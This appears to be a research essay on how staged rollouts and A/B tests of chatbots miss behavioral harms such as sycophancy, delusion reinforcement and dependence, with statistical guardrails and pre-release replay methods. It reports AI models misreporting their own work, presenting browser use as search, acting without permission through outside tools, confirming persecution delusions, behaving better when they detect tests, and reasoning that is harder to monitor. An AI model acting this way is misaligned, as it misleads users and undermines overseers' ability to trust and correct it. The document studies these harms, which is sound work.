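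In the model, this claim means that $b$ or $c$ is small. Both are probably small for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but the claim is less convincing for people who use it as a confidant. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is the reverse of the pattern on Ash, but neither finding proves that use caused the outcomes. In the ChatGPT study, for example, lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. The two findings suggest that heavy use can accompany improvement in one product and distress in another, so a company can't tell from the return rate alone whether engagement is healthy.

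Commercial targets increase the pressure to raise engagement. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI began to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, the decision was controversial among staff who didn't see why usage mattered. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He added that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

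Engineers can meet a target of this kind without making the model flatter people, for example through faster replies, better search or a cheaper subscription. But a team with ten weeks to raise daily use by 5% has a strong reason to adopt whichever version brings more people back, whatever their reasons. The timing adds to the concern, because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o only that August and was far less sycophantic. If users did find GPT-5 less appealing for that reason, the quickest way to meet the target would have been to restore some of the sycophancy OpenAI had removed.

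At the start of December 2025, Sam Altman followed with a "code red" memo. AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the memo called for work on speed, reliability and personalization, and delayed other products. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that the memo also asked for "better use of user signals", and interprets this as a plan to raise engagement even if that makes ChatGPT more sycophantic. The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that, since user signals can also reveal wrong answers and failed tasks.

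The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had used such signals before, to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned that relying on the choices too heavily could make the model unsafe, but the model was popular, so engineers kept using them in later updates.

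## Which harms do online signals fail to show?

A company that doesn't rely on its return rate can still miss serious harm. Some harms affect too few people to show up in a small test, or appear only after the test has ended. Others are common enough to detect, but nobody is looking for them, or they occur equally in both arms of the test. A larger canary helps only with harms that are too rare to show up in a small one.

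### Rare harms and harms nobody looks for

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania. About 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups partly overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions.

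ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people. A canary on 1% of users would include about 5,600 of them, and a test on 10,000 users would include about 7. In a test that small, even a doubling from 7 people in the control arm to 14 in the other could easily be chance. With 5,600 in each arm, a company could detect a rise as small as 5% if it recognized every case.

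In practice, false alarms would make the arms harder to compare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other users, it would add about 40,000 false cases to each arm of the 1% canary. The 5% rise, which is 280 people, would then be too small to distinguish from random variation, though a doubling would still be obvious.

In April 2025, sample size was one obstacle and the focus of OpenAI's investigations was another. If 0.07% of weekly users already showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, an A/B test on just 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have included about 350 of them. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for self-harm or distress.

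OpenAI had reasons to look for harm to users. As early as 2020, its safety and policy researchers worried about emotional dependence on Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

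OpenAI has since started searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but people still have to handle the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. Clinicians who rated the model's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

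### What the prevalence figures do not show

Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who suffer from them, so the 0.07% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, over 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the increase from 560,000 would come entirely from the growth in users.

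For a canary, measuring how the model replies to users with symptoms such as delusions is more useful than counting those users. A new version could stop confirming delusions without changing how many users have them. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live use. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests models before release on more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult.

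Researchers need evidence from outside the product to learn whether chatbots make people ill. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of electronic health records at a large medical center. The review linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of these cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This association doesn't establish that chatbots worsened the symptoms, since people who are becoming psychotic may turn to chatbots more often. But health records can show what happened to a patient after the conversation ended, which a chatbot company usually can't see.

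### Harms that appear after the test ends

A chatbot could make people lonelier or more dependent over months, but many A/B tests last a week or less. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began studying slower effects like these. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting month-long trial, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study.

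The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT scored worse on all four measures at the end of the month. These results control for each person's first score on the same measure, but they are only correlations because the researchers did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT.

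Some comparisons between randomized groups are also less secure than they seem. Participants with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, but only after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent. The form of interaction affected that time, as people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore a keener user than most in the text group, but typical of the engaging-voice group. Comparing people who spent equal time gives up part of the protection that random assignment provides against such differences between users.

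The trial provides little evidence about extreme use. Even its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas some people in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The researchers also didn't measure dependence and compulsive use until the end of the first week, so they could not detect earlier changes. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, acknowledges that meaningful changes in well-being may take longer than the study lasted.

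A company can't simply extend its usual A/B tests to measure loneliness, because loneliness doesn't appear in usage logs. Someone has to ask users about it repeatedly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) add that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Companies don't ask for that consent in an ordinary canary release.

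Slow effects can also be smaller than people fear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

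This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into ordinary use. It may be weaker evidence about the effects of flattery, which can appear in any conversation, while a given economic policy presumably comes up only occasionally. People may also resist arguments against a political view more than they resist praise.

The result also shows that a slow influence can be hard to detect. An experimenter who compared only final attitudes would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of the open conversation would take only about 120 per group. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger test, but OpenAI would have to survey their opinions, because neither ratings nor return visits measure them. A shift of 1 point across a whole electorate could still decide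 a close vote.

### Harms that users don't notice or even welcome

Users can't report a false belief as a harm while they still hold it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of conversation substantially changed people's beliefs. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

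An A/B test that used such ratings would have favored the misleading version. The experiment exaggerates the danger of an ordinary update, since developers don't normally tell a chatbot to promote conspiracies. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at persuading people to believe them. Later corrections also reversed the change in belief, but the people who had been misled had no reason to ask for a correction.

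Ratings do seem to reflect harm that users recognize. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in conversations that Claude had affected what people believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it.

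Among rated conversations, those in which users adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, while those in which users took actions they regretted had a far lower share than average. A company that watches its ratings might therefore notice that its model writes messages people regret sending, but would get too favorable an impression of a model that convinces people of a conspiracy. Even regret is an incomplete signal, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so.

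### Harms to people outside the conversation

A chatbot can harm people who never use it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them. Some users ended relationships because of these judgments. The partners were not part of the conversations and could not rate the responses. In conversations that might distort someone's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt.

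Experiments that measure only user satisfaction have the same problem. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made users less willing to apologize. Some of the harm falls on the other person, but a chatbot company collects feedback only from the user.

A classifier can find conversations in which the model condemns someone, but it cannot determine whether the condemnation is fair, because the transcript contains only the user's account. Some partners are abusive, and advice to leave them may protect the user. A rise in such advice after an update is therefore a reason for people to read the conversations, but it does not by itself show harm.

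### Harms that disappear in an average

A harm may be common within a small group and still barely affect the average. Phang and colleagues studied heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, people who had ranked among the top 1,000 by messages sent on at least one day. They ran classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 of these users to detect emotional content, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. For most classifiers, the majority of users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The most emotional tenth of users triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

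This barely showed in averages. A survey of 4,076 users compared 1,743 heavy users with a random sample of voice users, and the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up, so its respondents may not be typical. MIT Media Lab warns that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

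Even when a company measures the harm directly, the average can move in the wrong direction. Imagine that an update raises the share of conversations with signs of dependence from 30% to 50% for 1% of users, and lowers it from 1% to 0.7% for everyone else. If the company gives each user equal weight, the average changes from

$$0.01 \times 30\% + 0.99 \times 1\% = 1.29\%$$

to

$$0.01 \times 50\% + 0.99 \times 0.7\% \approx 1.19\%$$

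The dashboard shows an 8% improvement, while the people most at risk have become much more dependent.

Separate results for heavy users would reveal this if the company defines the group by people's behavior before the test. If it uses their behavior during the test, a version that makes more people dependent also changes who belongs to the group. Many of the new heavy users may have milder problems than the old ones, so the group's average could improve even though nobody in it is better off.

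There may also be more vulnerable users than the weekly figures suggest. Altman said serious problems affect "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. On that estimate, a test on 10,000 users would include 500 to 1,500 such people, though only about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A company that examined only the replies to those seven would learn little about how its model affects the others before they become ill.

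### Harms that need a long conversation or many users

Some faults appear only late in long conversations. Adam Raine, a California teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he took his own life in April 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 in October and found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. But according to Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, it still could not pick up harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI reports that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

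Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. For example, Claude typically confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, as the users moved from an initial suspicion to elaborate stories of organized stalking. A reviewer who saw only one of those replies might find it supportive, and would need the earlier messages to see how far the user's beliefs had moved.

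Short canaries make it harder to detect harms that develop over long conversations. In a two-day canary, any conversation the new version has handled from the start is at most two days old. Users may continue older conversations, but the old version wrote the earlier replies in those. The company can use them to test how the new version continues from the old version's replies, but not where it leads people when it has written every reply itself.

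Other harms depend on how many people use a version. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so 10% succeed. A company gives ten of them a new version that writes more persuasive cover letters, and two of the ten get jobs instead of one. An A/B test would record a doubled success rate, but the extra job came at another applicant's expense. After a full release there are still only 100 jobs, so the average success rate returns to 10%, and employers can learn less from a cover letter than before.

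Agents can interfere with each other in a similar way. One agent that retries a failed booking every second does little damage, but 10,000 of them could take the booking site down. A 1% canary may never create enough traffic to cause such an outage.

Users of a new version can also pass on what they learn from it to people in the control arm. If they repeat a false claim to friends who still have the old version, the harm grows while the difference between the arms shrinks. Costello and colleagues found that arguing people toward a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote, while arguing them away from one improved their posts considerably. This is somewhat reassuring, because people may pass on corrections more readily than falsehoods they learned from a chatbot, but mock posts are an uncertain guide to what people tell their friends.

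### Harms that affect both arms

An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions. Let $b$ be the rate of some harm among people who use no chatbot, $c$ the increase caused by anything the two versions share, and $v$ the further effect of each version. Then

$$r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} = (b + c + v_{\text{new}}) - (b + c + v_{\text{old}}) = v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}$$

The shared effect $c$ cancels, however large it is. A bigger test would measure $v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}$ more precisely but would still give no information about $c$. GG was also sycophantic, so comparing GPT-4o with it could not have shown whether GPT-4o's flattery was acceptable.

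The month-long trial had the same limitation. Across all its groups, participants became slightly less lonely but also had less contact with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change. They note that holidays or the season could have been responsible, and a comparison group without a chatbot over the same period would have helped test that.

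A shared effect can also grow over time. Sharma and colleagues found a gradual rise in potentially harmful conversations in a year of rated chats, with no sudden jump when Anthropic released new models. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't explain the whole trend. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it. If so, users in both arms of an A/B test would have changed together, and the test would have shown no difference.

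To detect shared harm, a company has to measure a version's absolute performance. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 was about 70% less sycophantic than GPT-4o. When OpenAI later tested the August version of GPT-5 on mental health conversations, only 27% of its replies met the company's standard, compared with 92% for the October version. The test deliberately uses hard cases, so the 27% figure doesn't measure the quality of the average reply, but it exposed a weakness that a comparison of sycophancy rates could not.

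| Harm | Why a staged rollout can miss it | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, such as a reply that confirms a delusion | The sample contains too few cases | A larger sample; test conversations likely to provoke it |
| Not yet a target, such as distress in early 2025 | Nobody counts the cases, however many there are | Open-ended reading of conversations; complaints; doctors' reports |
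| Delayed, such as growing dependence | The test ends first | Repeated surveys over months, with users' consent |
| Unnoticed or welcomed, such as a false belief | Users rate the conversation well | Fact-checks; later interviews with users |
| Borne by someone else, such as a user's partner | The person affected sends no feedback | Reports from non-users; studies that include both people |
| Concentrated in a small group | Other users' results outweigh it in the average | Separate results for groups defined before the test |
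| Dependent on long conversations | Reviewers see single replies, and the canary is short | Review of whole conversations; long test conversations |
| Dependent on wide use | A small canary does not create the conditions | Trials in whole schools or workplaces; simulations with many agents |
| Present in both arms | The shared effect cancels | A group without the chatbot; an absolute limit |

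## What would make staged rollouts catch more behavioral harm?

A company can catch more behavioral harm by measuring it directly or by waiting longer before it widens a release. These steps help only if a bad result changes what the company does, so it needs to set a rule beforehand for how it will respond to the results.

### A limit on how much worse a version may be

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse, whatever the decision metric shows. Since no test can prove that a rate has not risen at all, the company has to state the largest increase it will tolerate, $\delta$. It then releases the new version only if the upper confidence limit on the increase in harmful replies lies below $\delta$:

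$$(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}}) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}}) + \hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}})}{n}} < \delta$$

$\hat p$ is the share of conversations with a harmful reply in each arm, and $n$ is the number of conversations per arm. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit, so a version whose true increase is $\delta$ or more passes at most about 5% of the time.

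A weaker rule releases the version if the test finds no significant increase. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply in 10 of every 10,000 conversations, and the company will tolerate 2 more. The two rules can then disagree in both directions:

| Conversations per arm | Harmful replies, old and new | Increase per 10,000 | Upper limit per 10,000 | Significant increase? | Guardrail rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
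| 10,000 | 10 and 15 | 5 | 13.2 | No | Hold |
| 1 million | 1,000 and 1,010 | 0.1 | 0.84 | No | Release |
| 10 million | 10,000 and 10,400 | 0.4 | 0.63 | Yes | Release |

In the smallest test, harmful replies are 50% more common with the new version, but the gap could be due to chance, so the new version passes the weaker rule. It fails the guardrail rule because the true increase could be as large as 13. In the largest test, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the company said it would accept.

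Under the weaker rule, a worse version is also more likely to pass if the test is small. If the rate has risen from 10 to 15, a test with 10,000 conversations per arm will miss the increase and let the version pass about 74% of the time, compared with about 1% under the guardrail rule. But the guardrail rule delays good versions, because they need more data to pass. A version that is no worse than the old one needs about 310,000 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of passing, and halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

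Choosing $\delta$ is uncomfortable because, on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a tolerance of 2 in 10,000 permits 20,000 more harmful replies a day. The company should set $\delta$ before it sees any results. It should also set an absolute ceiling, because a series of releases could each use up the tolerance. If staff check the confidence limit repeatedly, they have to calculate it with a sequential method.

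A release can stay within an overall limit and still harm a small group. Wu and Xu distinguish hard limits, which must hold on every slice of traffic, from soft limits, which a stated fraction of the inputs in each slice may exceed. Checking a small slice requires much more traffic, though. If people discussing their mental health account for 1% of conversations, a test of that slice alone needs about 31 million conversations per arm to include 310,000 from that group.

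The company also has to count harmful replies, which in practice means running a classifier on both arms. OpenAI's comparison of sycophancy in GPT-5 and GPT-4o shows that this can work on live traffic. The company then has to adjust its tolerance to account for the classifier's errors. If the classifier catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, a true increase of 2 harmful replies per 10,000 raises the number of flags by only 1.19 per 10,000. The company has to use 1.19 as its limit, and the wrong flags raise the sample it needs from 310,000 to about 4.9 million per arm.

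eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs during development. A classifier that reads a sample of short chats in an A/B test should cost far less to run.

Some classifiers rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, which is a harder problem. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier misses more cases in the new arm than in the old one, a more deceptive version could look more honest.

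### Replaying past conversations through the new version

Before release, a company can also estimate how often a new version will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything that came after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a language model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After release, the same counts on real traffic show how accurate the forecast was.

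OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. In cases where the rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Replay's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

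For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that an even simpler forecast, that each rate would stay where it had been with the previous model, did about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories matter most for a release, though nobody knows in advance which they will be. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not strictly made before release, because the researchers used a version of the software that they had improved after the model came out, though they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

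The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

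Errors of this size make replay too imprecise for the guardrail rule above, which tolerated an increase of one-fifth. Replay is better suited to catching a doubling or a new kind of misbehavior before the canary starts. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. A company could also replay the old model on the same messages as a control, which should cancel some of the errors that affect both versions.

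Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognize as tests than written tests are. This matters because models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests.

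The method produces one reply per conversation, so it cannot show a user drifting into a delusion over 50 exchanges. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The ChatGPT study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something painful to discuss may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may underrepresent some of those most at risk.

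Agents are harder to replay because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, a judge model could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those resources.

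OpenAI has used such simulations on two later models. In a simulation based on its employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI released it. In a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

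Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right in 63.9% of comparisons. This is better than chance but not accurate enough to support a release decision.

### Expert reviewers and volunteers

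Experts can notice a fault that has no classifier, but a vague objection is easy to overrule. A blind comparison can measure the suspected fault. If the concern is flattery, for example, reviewers see two replies to the same message and pick the more flattering one, without knowing which version wrote which or how the A/B test came out. If they pick the new version in 120 of 200 pairs, the chance of a result at least that uneven would be below 1% if the versions were equally flattering. At two minutes a pair, the work takes one person less than seven hours.

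The larger drawback is that reviewers would have the power to block a release everyone else wants. OpenAI's testers were right about the GPT-4o update, but one case doesn't show how often such a veto would stop a good version. A company could find out by recording every objection, including those it overrules, and checking later which were justified. It would also need several reviewers, since even the clinicians who rated mental health replies for OpenAI disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time.

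An opt-in test phase is most useful for studying loneliness or dependence. Because the volunteers have agreed to take part, the company can ask them personal questions and follow them for weeks, which it can't do in an ordinary canary. But volunteers differ from other users, so they can't supply a reliable rate of harm. The phase also delays the launch and may miss the people in greatest difficulty, who are perhaps unlikely to volunteer.

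### Soak periods, holdouts and late surveys

A soak period is a fixed time for which a change must run at limited scale before the company widens it. It helps with harms that users take days to notice and report. Suppose reports arrive an average of five days after the harmful reply, with exponentially distributed delays. By the end of a soak of $T$ days, the company has received this share of the reports that the soak will eventually produce:

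$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-T/5}}{T/5}$$

The share is 18% after two days and 66% after fourteen. The fourteen-day soak also includes seven times as many conversations as the two-day soak, so the company has about 26 times as many reports before it decides.

A two-week soak delays every good update by two weeks. If a team ships weekly, two or more changes will be soaking at once, and their effects may be hard to separate. The team can bundle its changes into fewer releases, but then it has to work out which change caused a problem. It could instead reserve long soaks for changes that affect how the model treats people, and release others, such as a faster search tool, after a day or two.

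Holdouts last longer and can detect slow or accumulating harm. However, the company must keep an old model running, and some users stay on a version that may lack recent safety fixes. For a related reason, Slingshot AI refuses to run a holdout for its mental health chatbot. A company can compromise by giving the holdout urgent fixes and replacing its members every few months. This weakens the comparison because the group no longer uses exactly the old version and no member stays long enough to show the slowest effects.

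Even with a holdout, the company still has to measure whether people are better off. It could ask users, some weeks after a conversation, whether they acted on the advice and how it turned out. If 80% of users in one arm and 78% in the other say the model served them well, the company would need about 6,500 answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 5% response rate, that means sending about 130,000 invitations per arm.

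Nonresponse is a serious weakness of user surveys. People the model served badly may have stopped using it, and more than 60% of those recruited for the month-long ChatGPT trial did not finish. Users who still hold a false belief will report that all went well. The answers also come too late to stop an ordinary release.

Late surveys are most valuable for checking the faster signals. For example, a company could find out whether a high thumbs-up rate predicts good outcomes in coding but not in relationship advice. It could then stop using ratings to choose between versions in the areas where ratings mislead. In the model of quality and flattery, the surveys would provide evidence on $c$, the harm that flattery does.

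### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It committed to acting on proxy measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add an opt-in phase in some cases. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

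In April 2026, after the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line. It also promised a soak period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that could trade off against intelligence.

This last promise depends on engineers recognizing such a change in advance. The lower reasoning effort was an obvious trade-off, but Anthropic had planned the change that introduced the forgetfulness bug as an efficiency improvement, so its engineers might not have seen it as a trade-off. Better code review could help. When Anthropic gave the faulty code and the related repositories to both models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, though this test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about.

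Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to observe a soak period unless the company publishes when each share of users received a change.

More is public about OpenAI, which measured sycophancy in GPT-5's A/B tests within months of its promise. For GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use, an earlier check than the promise required. But OpenAI introduced it along with other protections against harmful cyber actions, so this is weak evidence of how the company would treat a model that flatters people.

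The evidence on known limitations is less favorable. In the GPT-6.1 Terra entry of its *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI explains which plans and workspaces get the model and praises its speed and writing, but lists no behavioral weaknesses. This is a single entry, for a model offered in Codex and ChatGPT Work but not in ordinary chat, and OpenAI may describe the model's weaknesses elsewhere.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

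The clearest case of OpenAI blocking a launch over behavior came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026), reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But internal tests found two regressions. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

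Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI shelved it and decided to work on the safety of later models.

An A/B test might well have favored this model, because an agent that finishes the job without interrupting and then reports that everything went well is pleasant to use until the user discovers what it did. OpenAI stopped the model before general release, so it was never tested on the public.

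The decision fits the May 2025 promise, which named deception as a ground for blocking a launch, but that doesn't show the promise caused the decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under new pressure over the misuse of its models. Zeff adds that there had been repeated reports that summer of AI systems going rogue.

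Deception about actions is also easier to establish than flattery. Engineers can check an agent's report against a log of what it did, but they have no similar record of how much praise a business plan deserved. So OpenAI's willingness to hold back an agent that misreports its work is only weak evidence that it would hold back a popular chatbot because experts found it too agreeable.

### Testing on people who have not agreed

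A canary exposes people to a version that may harm them, usually without asking them, but releasing the version to everyone at once does the same to far more people. If a faulty version harms one user in 10,000 each week, a full release to 500 million people harms 50,000 in the first week, while a 1% canary harms 500.

This reply is sound only if the company can detect the harm and would then stop the rollout. A canary that doesn't measure the harm exposes 1% of users first and everyone else later, so the 500 people bear a risk that protects nobody. The reply also doesn't justify skipping tests that put no users at risk, such as replay, or running an experiment to learn which of two versions keeps people talking longer.

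If a company asked users to consent to each canary release, it would test only on volunteers. It could still assign them to versions at random and compare the versions fairly, but the results might not hold for people who declined. An account setting that lets users opt out of early versions would skew the sample less, provided that few people use it. Experiments on users' emotional well-being need specific consent, as the researchers who studied heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode argued.

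Minors and people in distress have the strongest claim to protection and are among those a faulty version could hurt most. If a company leaves them out of every canary, the full release becomes the first test of how the version treats them. It makes more sense to leave them out of the first stage, test the version on replayed and expert-written conversations about their problems, and then include them in a small later stage with a stricter limit and quick human review. To do this, the company has to identify them, and its estimates of age and distress will sometimes be wrong.

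Existing law leaves most of this to the company. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, generally covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it seldom applies to a company's tests of its own product. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for certain real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and protection for test subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk.

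The duties that apply after release focus on much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's practices for models covered by the EU law, includes monitoring and incident response and addresses California's law on frontier AI, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework defines systemic risk as a single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people, one at a time, to trust bad advice could do a great deal of damage without any incident of that size.
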